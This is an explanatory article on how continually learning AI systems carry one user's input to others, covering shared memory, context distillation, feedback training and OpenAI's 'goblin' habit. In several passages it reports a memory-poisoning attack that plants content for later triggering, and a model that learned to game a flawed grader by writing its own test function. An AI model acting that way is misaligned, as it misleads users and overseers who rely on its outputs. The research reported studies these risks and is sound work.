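# Cross-user contamination and the provenance of behaviour in AI systems that keep learning

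## How a learning system carries one user's input to another

Some AI systems keep changing after release based on how people use them. This is called continual learning, and it takes two broad forms. A developer or an automatic process can adjust the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that the model uses to compute its responses), or the system can save notes and consult them later. In both forms, what the system learns from one person may affect the answers it gives to others. This often helps, but when it makes another person's result worse, it is called cross-user contamination.

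*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how one user's input can affect another's results with an example of a shared agent, a language model that can take actions such as running database queries. One user asks the agent to count last year's patients and gets the right answer, 0. A second user makes the same request but adds a house rule that "last year" means the past twelve months. The agent answers 2, which is right under that rule, and saves the exchange. A third user, who has never heard of the rule, then asks the original question and also gets 2. This answer is wrong because the third user meant the calendar year, and nothing in it shows that it uses the second user's definition.

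Instructions enter such a system at several levels, called deployment layers. The developer's training affects every copy of the model. An operator (a company that builds a product on the model) instructs the model through a system prompt, which is text the operator puts before the conversation. Users type messages, and tools return web pages, files or database rows, which may also contain instructions.

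Everything except the training reaches the model as text. Suppose a furniture shop's system prompt requires prices without tax. For each reply, the software sends the model that prompt and the conversation so far, and the model computes the reply from this text and its weights. Nothing in the chat, including praise or correction, changes the weights. When the customer leaves, the software stops sending the text, and a conversation at another shop starts from the same weights with a different prompt. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers freeze the weights at deployment, and that what looks like recall in an assistant such as Anthropic's Claude comes from a separate database.

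The tax rule can therefore reach a stranger only if some process copies it out of the conversation to a place that other people's conversations also draw on. Shared learned state is the general name for anything a system has learned and applies to more than one user, along with the places that hold it.

### Where learning persists

Changes to the main weights reach the most users. Developers can train on conversations and ratings in several ways. Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one, so the shop's tax rule, for instance, would no longer need to be in the prompt. Preference tuning makes preferred answers more likely and rejected answers less likely. Reinforcement learning trains the model to produce outputs with a higher reward, a number that scores each output and may be based on users' clicks or ratings. Each round of training produces a new checkpoint,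 a saved version of the weights, and the training affects everyone whose requests go to that checkpoint, whichever operator they came through. Changes usually take weeks or months to arrive, though the code editor Cursor has shortened its cycle to about five hours.

A lesson such as the tax rule is spread across a great many weights that also serve other purposes, so nobody can open a checkpoint and find the line that contains it. The sure ways to remove it are to return to an earlier checkpoint, which discards everything else learned since, or to repeat the training without the data in question. Because lessons share weights, training on new material can also overwrite what a network could do before, an effect that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that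 safety training has no separate protection, because the patterns that make a model refuse harmful requests are in the same weights that continual learning would update.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer can train and swap while the main model stays fixed. Transformer compares the popular technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), to a sticky note in a cookbook, and says it needs as much memory as a short phone video. Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers adjust Gemini models this way. An operator may load an adapter for a single customer or share one among all its customers, in which case one customer's data can affect the others. Because an adapter costs much less to train than the main model, it can also be updated more often. Its weights are no easier to interpret than the main model's, but unloading it restores the original model and removes everything the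 adapter learned, good or bad, all at once.

Memory entries are mostly text, such as notes, summaries, records of past exchanges and, in some systems, the whole transcript. The software selects entries that look relevant and adds them to the text of a new request, so an entry can affect the next request after it is saved. An entry may belong to one user, a team or a group of agents. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives the example of several subagents of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that share a file of notes called CLAUDE.md.

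People can read such an entry, and correcting it takes effect at once. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes an experiment that Anthropic published on 6 November 2026. Claude played the video game Pokémon Red with a folder of its own notes, one of which put a building on the wrong side of a mountain. Claude therefore treated the mountain as already crossed, fell from the same ledge three times and walked back to the previous town. A review between sessions, which Anthropic calls dreaming, compared the notes with the verbatim log and corrected the entry. Claude then reached the next city in just under two thousand steps. The experiment had only one player, but in a shared folder the same error would have misled every agent that read it.

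A memory's size also affects how easily a person can read it. In the same research, an older model, Sonnet 3.7, wrote nearly a million characters of notes in 413 files over about ten thousand steps of the game. The newer Fable 5 wrote about 43,000 characters in ten files, which a person can check in an afternoon.

Saved code and skills (stored procedures that an agent runs or follows again) can change as fast as notes, and the same groups can share them. They are harder to inspect because a working program may contain a local convention that looks like part of the solution, such as a line that rounds costs to whole numbers. Yang and colleagues tried rewriting each interaction to remove local rules before storing it. This worked well when the shared state was conversation, but left substantial risk when it included executable code. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) compared session context,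 memory and reusable skills in attack experiments and found that skills were the most vulnerable overall.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* treats three questions about updates as most important for safety: whether people can read them, whether they can take a system arbitrarily far from the checkpoint its developer tested, and whether many instances share them. Unreadable, unlimited and shared updates are the worst combination, because nobody could find a bad change in a file or simply remove it. Updates stored as text are safer on most of these counts, but the essay concedes that an agent whose lessons are all in files can easily copy them elsewhere.

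### Contamination as a comparison

An odd answer alone does not establish contamination. The third user in the patient example might have got 2 by chance, or because the model interprets "last year" loosely regardless of earlier input. The definition therefore compares the result the later user gets when the earlier input is in the state with the result they would get without it.

Yang and colleagues set this out with three operations. A write operation *W* adds an interaction to the shared state *S*. A read operation *R* selects the part of the state that bears on a new request. The agent itself is a function *f*, which produces an answer from the request and that selection. Let *S* be the state before the earlier user's interaction and *S*⁺ the state after *W* has added it. For a later user's request *x*, and leaving out the symbols for who is asking, the two results are:

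Without the earlier input: *f*(*x*, *R*(*S*, *x*))

With the earlier input: *f*(*x*, *R*(*S*⁺, *x*))

The earlier interaction has contaminated the later one if the added material accounts for the difference and the difference is harmful by the standard of the later user's task. Testing the first condition requires repeated runs, because a language model can give different answers to the same request. Yang and colleagues ran each pairing of a source and a later task three times, and kept only tasks that the agent got right in the clean state. With the added material, its output changed in 57 to 71 percent of runs, depending on the dataset. The second condition depends on what the later user wanted. If the third user had also meant the past twelve months, the inherited rule would have been convenient.

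Yang and colleagues study only contamination from users who mean no harm, and only through memory and stored context. In the wider sense, cross-user contamination also includes deliberate interference and changes to a model's weights. For weights, *S* and *S*⁺ are checkpoints trained without and with the user's input, and comparing them requires a training run. Differential privacy uses the same comparison to guarantee a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a training process produces.

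Much of what passes between users is useful. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, distinguish procedures from preferences. One employee's method for solving a coding problem may help everyone in a firm, but that employee's naming convention may not. The paper's system, ShareMem, pools procedures across users and takes preferences only from the current user's own memory. On Mind2Web, a test of agents on real websites, ShareMem raised the rate of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points across all four models tested, compared with a memory that held only the user's own history.

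A variant of ShareMem also retrieved other users' preferences, each labelled with its source and marked as only a hint. The labels did not reliably stop these preferences from lowering scores. On MemoryCode, which tests whether a model follows coding instructions from earlier sessions, all four models scored lower with this variant than with ShareMem, by 1.3 to 7.6 points out of 100. Gemma 4-26B scored 50.1, compared with 56.9 when it had its own user's preferences and no shared experience.

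*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, states that a write to shared state may preserve or narrow an item's scope, the range in which it applies, but must never silently widen it. The second user's definition of "last year" applied to only one query, but the agent stored it without that limit, so it then applied to everyone.

### Accident, attack and disclosure

The contamination was an accident, but an attacker can use the same path on purpose. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* describes a two-stage attack in which adversarial content gets into the stored state and a later, unrelated request activates it, even if the person making that request has no bad intent. Agents that mostly withstood attacks within a single interaction remained vulnerable to this delayed form. An accident and an attack may look identical to the person who receives the bad answer, but the difference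 matters to whoever builds the defence, because an attacker, unlike an honest colleague, will rephrase an entry until it gets past a filter.

Disclosure of private data is a separate failure. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments with synthetic users that traced it to pooled retrieval, in which a search over all users' memories returns another user's entries. Partitioning the store, filtering entries by owner, or checking who owns the search results could each block that path. Such a leak can occur even when the answer is correct, and contamination can make an answer wrong, as with the count of 2, without revealing anything private about the second user. Access rules therefore solve only part of the problem. Coworkers may be allowed to see one another's conventions and still get wrong answers because of them, and a strict partition would also end the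 useful transfer that Hu and colleagues measured.

### Three strengths of provenance evidence

The provenance of a behaviour consists of the inputs, data or training signals that caused it, and who supplied them. The weakest evidence of provenance is a record of origin, which is a log or label giving an item's supplier, time and deployment layer. Such a record is easy to make when the item is stored but often impossible to reconstruct afterwards. In the patient example, it would show that the second user's definition entered the memory and, if the system also logs retrieval, that the model retrieved it when the third user asked. It would not show whether the answer would have been different without that definition. Later processing can also separate an item from its record of origin. Dreaming, as Qubit describes it, can rebuild old notes into a wiki-like collection of linked pages. In a store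 with many contributors, a page might merge remarks from several of them, and their names would be lost unless the rewriting kept them.

Training data attribution statistically estimates which training examples caused a given behaviour, for instance by calculating how the behaviour would change if one example counted for slightly more or less. It can help trace the sources of behaviour stored in a model's weights, where there is no entry to look up. The calculations are approximate, so a high score is a reason to suspect an example, but the connection still needs checking.

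The strongest evidence that a source caused a behaviour comes from removing the source and repeating the learning. If the behaviour disappears, and returns when the source is put back, the source made the difference. Yang and colleagues could easily do something close to this because they had a copy of the memory from before the source interaction. A large model would have to be trained more than once with the source and more than once without it, because training is partly random. Deleting only the original entry is a weaker test, since the memory may still contain a summary or program that the agent wrote under its influence. Even repeating the learning in full can mislead when sources overlap. If two customers taught a system the same rule, removing either one's input may change nothing, even though the rule came only from them.

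### How far deployed systems learn from use in late 2026

In late 2026, AI systems learn from use mostly through stored memory or retraining between releases, and their weights are still rarely updated during use. The essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, which was online by June 2026, criticises the laboratories for this. It estimates that 30 to 50 percent of their computing power goes to serving users, and that almost nothing from that work is used to improve the model. It also gives the opposing case: if a context window (the text a model can take into account at once) could hold an employee's first six months on the job, updating the weights might be unnecessary. The essay replies that such a store would have to keep growing with every user, whereas learning in weights compresses experience and so generalises better. Which approach prevails matters for contamination,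 because lessons kept in context mostly stay in a form that people can read and delete.

Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, a startup with 18 employees, already sells retraining on feedback. Its platform connects an open model to a customer's applications, collects data on how well the model performs and retrains it automatically. Its clients include Harvey, which uses the service to train models in contract analysis, and the chip maker Nvidia. The founders say that people keep control of the training.

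*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) addresses a limit of current models, which cannot move what they learn in context into their long-term parameters. Google Research presented the method on 27 October 2026 as the sleep framework, and Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* explains its two phases. While awake, the model holds new information in fast, short-term components. It then stops taking input and distils that information into previously dormant groups of weights, which avoids overwriting older knowledge, before training on a filtered set of examples it generated itself. In a test on a sequence of unfamiliar languages, the model learned each new one with almost no loss of the earlier ones. Google has not announced a product that works this way. Search Engine Journal notes that if one ships, the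 knowledge in the weights would change on a cycle that nobody outside the company can see.

In a preprint of 16 November 2026, an open model with 27 billion weights edited some of its own weights. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the best edit raised accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and the newspaper found no independent replication. The model worked from practice problems, not from users' input.

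Companies may hold back the more open-ended kinds of learning even once they work. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* says developers might plausibly keep agents with unlimited weight updates mostly in house and frequently release tested snapshots of them. Outside users would still talk to a frozen checkpoint, and anything the agent had learned from one source would reach all of them at once in the next snapshot.

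## How a prompt's instructions become part of a model's weights

Context distillation deliberately moves an instruction out of one prompt and into weights that many people use, as contamination does by accident. Distillation is useful to developers because a prompt takes up room in the context window, and the model has to process it again for every request.

### The procedure

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Context distillation uses these probabilities to train a model to follow a prompt's instructions without the prompt. For example, the furniture shop's system prompt requires prices without tax. The developer collects questions like those shoppers ask and makes two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher's weights stay fixed, and it receives each question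 with the shop's prompt in front of it. The student receives only the question. At each point in an answer, the training program compares the two sets of next-token probabilities and adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. After enough questions, the student quotes prices without tax even though its input doesn't mention the rule.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For two distributions *P* and *Q*, summing over every token *v*, it is:

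*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*v*) log [*P*(*v*) / *Q*(*v*)]

The divergence is zero when the two agree. Write *C* for the prompt, *x* for the question and the answer so far, *p*₀ for the teacher and *p*_θ for the student with weights θ. Training then minimises the average of:

*D*(*p*₀(· | *C*, *x*) ‖ *p*_θ(· | *x*))

The prompt *C* appears only on the teacher's side, so the student has no way to make the behaviour depend on it.

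Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced the method with a prompt of fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. They used a list of numbers to show how it differs from training on the prompt's text. A model that has just read the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, while a model trained on that list learns the counting pattern but does not predict that a new text will begin with 64. Distillation trains a model to predict as if it had just read the prompt. In tests, the distilled and prompted models reduced toxic output by similar amounts, and contractors slightly preferred the prompted one, choosing it in about 53 percent of comparisons. They suggested that repeated distillation might give a model "a long-term memory or pseudo-identity".

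In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), Snell, Klein and Zhong let the teacher's and student's inputs differ in other ways. For example, the teacher could receive detailed instructions and write out its working, while the student learned to give the final answer directly. That same year, Choi and colleagues distilled short prompts that defined a persona, according to the review in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024).

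In this early work, the student trained on text it had not written. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) have the student write each answer without the prompt. The teacher, which is given the prompt, then computes its own probabilities for that answer, so the training corrects mistakes the student actually makes. Ye, Dong and colleagues also reverse the divergence, to *D*(*p*_θ ‖ *p*₀), which is large when the student favours tokens the teacher would rarely write, and small even if the student ignores some of the teacher's less common answers. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) combines the student's own answers with the original direction, so a developer can choose who writes the training text separately from the direction of the divergence.

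### Experiments with distilled prompts

Ye and colleagues distilled one system prompt for medical questions and another for recognising unsafe statements. Each run took 50 training steps with 128 questions per step, or 6,400 answers in all, and they tested the result on 500 questions they had held back. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Model and prompt | No prompt | Prompt present | Earlier distillation | On-policy distillation |
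|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, safety | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |

The distilled models did better without the prompt than the original models did with it. The prompt's content cannot explain all of that gain. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) reports that distillation substantially improved Qwen3 models at competition maths even when the teacher's extra text did not contain the solution to the problem. In some settings, shuffled solutions worked better than the correct ones. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that a particular instruction has entered the weights. A better test for the furniture shop would be to count the answers that leave out tax and compare that number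 with the number from a model distilled from an unrelated prompt.

Distillation can also affect subjects the prompt didn't cover. When Ye and colleagues distilled the safety prompt into a smaller Qwen model, the on-policy version kept its accuracy on medical questions, while the earlier method ended about 4 points lower. The operator who wrote the prompt may also notice a change. *When Context Returns* (2026) found that giving the trained model the distilled prompt again often lowered its performance, including on problems it solved without the prompt. Adding a training term that tied the model's answers with the prompt to its answers without it reduced the harm in 12 of 14 configurations.

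The distilled text can also come from a model's own experience. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues had a small model play the grid game Frozen Lake, write down general lessons, and then absorb the best set through distillation. Its success rate rose from 6.3 to 38.3 percent. They propose that a deployed model could gather such experience "across diverse users" and that developers could periodically consolidate it into a student model.

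### Learning from the user's next message

People often reply to a bad answer by saying what was wrong with it, and the model can then usually do better. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use such replies as a training signal. Their method is a form of self-distillation in which the same model is both teacher and student, but only the teacher sees the user's next message.

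Suppose a user asks for an email to a colleague, and the model writes one that begins "Hey". The user replies, "Rewrite in a formal, professional tone". The training program gives the model the original request again, adds the reply as a future message, and recomputes the probability of every token in the original email. With *x* for the request, *o* for the reply, *y*ᵢ for a token and *y*₍<ᵢ₎ for the tokens before it, the signal is:

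*A*ᵢ = log [π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *o*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎) / π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎)]

If "Hey" had a probability of 30 percent before the reply and 3 percent after it, *A*ᵢ is about −2.3, and training makes the word less likely. In a similar example, Kleine Buening and colleagues found large negative values for "Hey", "Quick" and "Just". When the user instead changed the subject and asked for 27 × 4, the values stayed close to zero.

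Training on the correction changes the model's weights so that it writes the next work email more formally without needing a complaint first. That is convenient if the same person is asking. If the weights are shared, a stranger who likes a casual tone also gets the formal one, because the training example contains the request and the complaint but nothing that limits the complaint to one person.

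Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four open models on 14,000 real conversations, containing about 50,000 exchanges, from WildFeedback, a collection filtered for replies that contain feedback. Qwen3-8B improved on all five of the main measures, and its score on AlpacaEval, where another model judges the answers, rose from 49.3 to 51.9. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard maths and coding questions. When trained on unfiltered conversations, Qwen3-8B gained less and lost 0.6 points on the hard questions. Training on real users' replies can evidently improve a model in general, but benchmark averages cannot show whether one group's taste has displaced another's.

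To test personalisation, the same researchers used language models to simulate users. One simulated user wanted concise, casual answers for beginners. A judging model preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original in more than 85 percent of comparisons after 50 exchanges, and in more than 95 percent after 200. In another run, the user's preference reversed after 250 exchanges, and the model soon adapted. This is useful when one person changes their mind, but if the preferences had belonged to two people sharing the weights, learning the second would have undone what the model learned from the first.

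In a longer run, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another, over 500 exchanges each, and kept the earlier ones as it learned the later ones. No run had users with opposing preferences training the same model at the same time. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method cannot distinguish harmless feedback from attempts at manipulation.

This training can happen between releases. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes a system in which a separate server extracts lessons from users' corrections, repeated questions and tool outputs, so an agent can keep working while its model learns.

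### The average over many customers

Suppose a developer trains a model on the logs of many operators after removing their system prompts. One operator is a furniture shop, whose prompt causes its assistant to include the sentence "Prices exclude tax" in 90 percent of its answers. The sentence appears in 1 percent of the answers from all other operators' assistants. The shop accounts for 5 percent of the questions in the logs.

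Ordinary training on logs makes the logged answers more probable. If *r* is the share of logged answers that contain the sentence, and *p* is the probability that the model learns to include it, the average loss is:

−*r* log *p* − (1 − *r*) log(1 − *p*)

This is lowest when *p* equals *r*. Here, *r* is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0545, so the best-fitting rate is about 5.5 percent. Other customers would see the sentence more than five times as often as before, though none of them asked for it.

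The model can also tell subjects apart. If the shop sends 80 percent of all questions about furniture prices, the sum for that subject becomes 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.722. A rival furniture seller with no such rule would get the sentence in about 72 percent of its answers, and some of its customers would misread the price. More generally, let *w*ₖ(*x*) be the share of questions like *x* that come from customer *k*, and *q*ₖ(*y* | *x*) the probability of answer *y* under that customer's prompt. The best fit is the traffic-weighted average:

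*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ(*x*) *q*ₖ(*y* | *x*)

The same model can produce both the 5.5 and the 72 percent figures. If all of the shop's questions are about furniture prices, and such questions make up 6.25 percent of the traffic, the sentence appears in 72 percent of answers on furniture prices, 1 percent of the rest, and about 5.5 percent overall. An auditor who sampled answers at random could mistake this for a mild, general drift. In practice, a short training run may stop before the model reaches the average, and a developer who removes duplicates or limits each customer's share changes how much each customer's data counts toward that average.

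Reversing the divergence in distillation changes the best fit. *Flux-OPD* (2026) gives the objective for a student that learns from several contexts as the average of *D*(*p*_θ ‖ *q*ₖ). The distribution that minimises this average is a weighted geometric mean, which raises each customer's probability to the power of its traffic share, multiplies the results together and rescales the product. If we treat the sentence as a single yes-or-no choice, its rate is about 1.4 percent when the shop sends 5 percent of the questions, and about 70 percent when it sends 80 percent. The reversed objective nearly removes a small customer's habit from the general model, but gives little protection on a subject that one customer dominates.

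When people's preferences conflict, averaging may cancel them or favour the larger group. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) studied this in reward models, which learn to predict the answers people prefer. In its experiments, clients trained a shared model without pooling their data. When opposing preferences were evenly balanced, the shared model did no better than chance. But it had kept what the clients agreed on, and a few steps of training on one client's data made it better for that client than a central model trained only on the client's group. When the groups were unequal in size, the shared model favoured the majority's preferences, and a few steps were no longer enough to adapt it to the minority's. The paper's remedy is to identify the groups during training and sample them more evenly. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized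 Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) objects to averaging itself, because it serves a hypothetical user whose preferences may match no real person's.

### Keeping the prompt in the training data

If the developer leaves each system prompt in the training input, the best fit is no longer an average over customers. The model can learn to write the tax sentence in 90 percent of answers under the shop's prompt and in 1 percent under the others. But the training objective measures fit only on the prompts in the data, so it doesn't constrain what the model does under a new customer's prompt. If every example contains the shop's prompt, a model that always adds the sentence fits the data as well as one that adds it only when the prompt is there.

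In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how far a behaviour spreads when the system prompt is kept during training. They trained 120 versions of two small open models, each on one of four behaviours under one of 15 system prompts, and tested them under other prompts. One behaviour, mentioning goblins, was based on an incident at OpenAI in which a habit trained under one personality's prompt appeared elsewhere. The habit spread widely in models trained under "You are a helpful assistant". Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0 percent of its answers under that prompt and 39.4 percent under others. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 60.1 and 50.5 percent. With three other training prompts, the habit rarely spread, averaging 63.8 percent under the training prompt and 0.4 percent under others.

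Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to a default persona, the character a model shows without a system prompt, which also influences its behaviour under other prompts. For each prompt, they measured how far the model's internal activations were from its activations without a system prompt. The greater this distance before training, the more the behaviour stayed with its prompt (average correlation 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama). They present the distance only as a way to rank prompts, and it cannot be used to predict how far a given behaviour will spread.

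How well a prompt confines a habit also depends on the model's earlier training. A model that had already learned the goblin habit without a system prompt mentioned goblins in 46.4 percent of answers under unrelated prompts. Further training under one of the three prompts that had confined the habit well raised this to 68.0 percent. So if a service retrains repeatedly, a test showing that one customer's data stayed confined in an earlier checkpoint may not hold for a later one.

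Labelling each example with a customer number would not be enough either. In a related test, Zhao and colleagues trained Llama on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each with a system message giving the same session number. The model then gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to general questions in 57.1 percent of cases when the prompt included that number, and in 48.8 percent under other prompts.

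These examples lacked contrast. The researchers supplied it with a second training term that penalises the model for departing from its original behaviour when there is no system prompt. This reduced the behaviour's rate under other prompts from 48.8 to 3.3 percent in the session-number test, and from 39.4 to 4.5 percent for Qwen's goblins, without weakening the behaviour under the training prompt. Mixing in the original model's answers worked about as well. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) similarly found less leakage when clean examples came with varied prompts than when they all had the same neutral one. In pooled logs, other customers' conversations provide some of this contrast, but least where one customer sends most of the questions.

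Even when a model learns a condition, it may not be the one the developer intended. The evidence comes from inoculation prompting, in which developers train a model on unwanted behaviour under a prompt that asks for it, so that the behaviour stays tied to that prompt. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained models on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models rarely misbehaved by default, but did so under "You are evil" and, to some extent, under "You write secure code". In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), an unwanted persona returned under prompts that meant the opposite of the training prompt or merely shared a few words with it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that behaviour meant to be confined to an invented marker could also appear without the marker. Similarly, a model could apply a rule learned under one operator's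 prompt when serving another operator whose prompt is worded similarly.

Some personalisation methods apply the same idea to individuals by keeping a description of the user in the training input. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, link each preference to a persona drawn from the user's history. Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, write down guesses about a user's preferences, each with a confidence score, and include them in the input to both teacher and student. People can read and revise these guesses, and because the student has them in its input, its weights don't have to encode one person's wishes as the default. With conversation summaries added, the method beat self-distillation on raw histories in all nine comparisons, by 0.4 to 6.5 points.

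Most of the improvement came from training the weights. On a flight-recommendation task, Qwen3.5-9B predicted users' choices with 41.7 percent accuracy before training and 46.8 percent with the written guesses in its prompt. Self-distillation on raw histories raised accuracy to 74.4 percent, and adding the guesses to the training raised it to 76.0 percent. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) separates users more strictly by training shared parameters on one group of users and then freezing them. Each new user's data changes only a short list of numbers belonging to that user, so new users cannot affect one another through the weights, though they all inherit whatever the shared parameters learned from the first group.

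## How training for one ChatGPT personality changed answers for everyone

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI investigated why its ChatGPT models kept comparing things to goblins and gremlins. It traced the habit to a reward it had applied under a single system prompt. That prompt defined a personality users could choose, but the habit also appeared in conversations with people who had never chosen it. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026). The cause was OpenAI's own training, so this was not cross-user contamination in the strict sense, which requires another user's or customer's input. But a customer's data could affect other users through the weights in the same way, and OpenAI measured the habit at several points in that process.

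### A habit concentrated in one personality

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few creature metaphors asked colleagues to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. These figures do not identify the cause of the increase. OpenAI did not find the level of use especially alarming.

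The habit grew with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Some users complained that "goblin" appeared in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. A second analysis found the creatures mostly in conversations where the user had selected "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT offered. Its system prompt called for "playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses and 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives:

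Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 ≈ 26.7

All other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 ≈ 0.34

Responses under the Nerdy personality contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as responses elsewhere. OpenAI reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly, so it began looking for a cause in the part of the system built to produce a nerdy style.

The concentration alone did not show that training was the cause. Almost any model will use more whimsical metaphors when a prompt asks for playfulness, even if training never rewarded them, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games. But neither explains the growth from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training that teaches its models to follow personality prompts.

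### Comparing answers to the same task

OpenAI used Codex, its programming agent, to compare answers its models had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score answers containing either word higher in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets.

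The compared answers responded to the same task, so a difference in topic cannot easily explain the result. A reward that scores answers with these words higher would also make the words more common. But two answers to the same task differ in more than one word. An answer that mentions a goblin may be livelier throughout, and the reward may have favoured the liveliness. Replacing "goblin" with a plain noun and scoring the answer again would separate the two effects, but OpenAI reports no such test. The 76.2 percent is the share of datasets in which the difference was positive, and OpenAI does not report the average size of the difference.

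OpenAI also does not explain who or what produced the scores. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) refers to rankings by human evaluators, but OpenAI's account mentions only a reward signal. The habit can therefore be traced to a particular reward, but not to the people or model whose preferences that reward reflected.

### How the habit spread beyond its prompt

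OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so the comparison could not explain goblins in other conversations. The company then tracked how often the words appeared during training, in samples with and without the prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they also rose "by nearly the same relative proportion" without it.

Nerdy responses still mentioned goblins far more often than other responses did. OpenAI did not publish the rates, but made-up ones that fit its percentages show the difference. Suppose that 3.9 percent of Nerdy responses mention a goblin and 0.05 percent of other responses do, which gives the ratio of 78. In a million responses, the 25,000 from Nerdy would contain 975 mentions, or two-thirds of the total, and the other 975,000 would contain about 488. If training triples both rates, Nerdy's rises by 7.8 percentage points to 11.7 percent, and the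 rate for other responses rises by 0.1 points to 0.15 percent. A single user might never notice the smaller increase, although across a large service it adds up to many odd answers.

Equal relative growth is what we'd expect if the reward changed something that both kinds of conversation use. Let *p* be the probability of a creature word before training and *p*′ the probability afterwards. If training adds the same amount *c* to the word's log-odds whether or not the prompt is there, then:

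log [*p*′ / (1 − *p*′)] = log [*p* / (1 − *p*)] + *c*

When *p* is small, *p*′ is approximately *p* multiplied by e^*c*. Both rates therefore grow by about the same factor, and the prompt still has its own large effect. OpenAI does not propose this explanation, and other mechanisms could produce similar curves.

The tracking shows that mentions of creatures also increased in answers given without the Nerdy prompt during the same training. It does not rule out the possibility that another reward in that training also favoured whimsical language. To test this, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without the Nerdy reward and check whether the mentions still increased, and it does not report having done so. OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training.

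An experiment on a much smaller model shows that the effect of a reward given under one prompt can spread this way. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on programming problems, always under a prompt describing an expert Python programmer. The grader mistakenly accepted any answer that defined its own test function, provided the function ran without an error. The untrained model never exploited this flaw. After training, the model exploited it in 49.8 percent of answers under the programmer prompt, 41.8 percent with no system prompt, and 53.6 percent under a prompt with instructions to solve problems normally and avoid such tricks. Cheating a grader differs from choosing a metaphor, but this experiment includes a comparison with the untrained model, which OpenAI's account lacks.

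### From rewarded answers to the next model

Reinforcement learning was only the first step. Developers also use supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, often taken from earlier models. OpenAI describes a feedback loop between the two. Reinforcement learning rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers happen to mention creatures, so the model starts mentioning them more often. Developers then put some of its answers into the fine-tuning data, and training on those makes mentions of creatures even more likely.

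Even a slight preference can compound in such a loop. Suppose a selection process is 1.5 times as likely to keep an answer that mentions a goblin as one that doesn't. If the model learns to match the rate in the selected examples, goblins that start in 0.05 percent of answers will appear in 0.075 percent after one round and about 0.25 percent after four, though no single round makes a striking difference. The habit can also spread beyond its original context if developers store the answers without the prompts that produced them, as context distillation does on purpose. OpenAI does not say whether its examples kept the Nerdy prompt.

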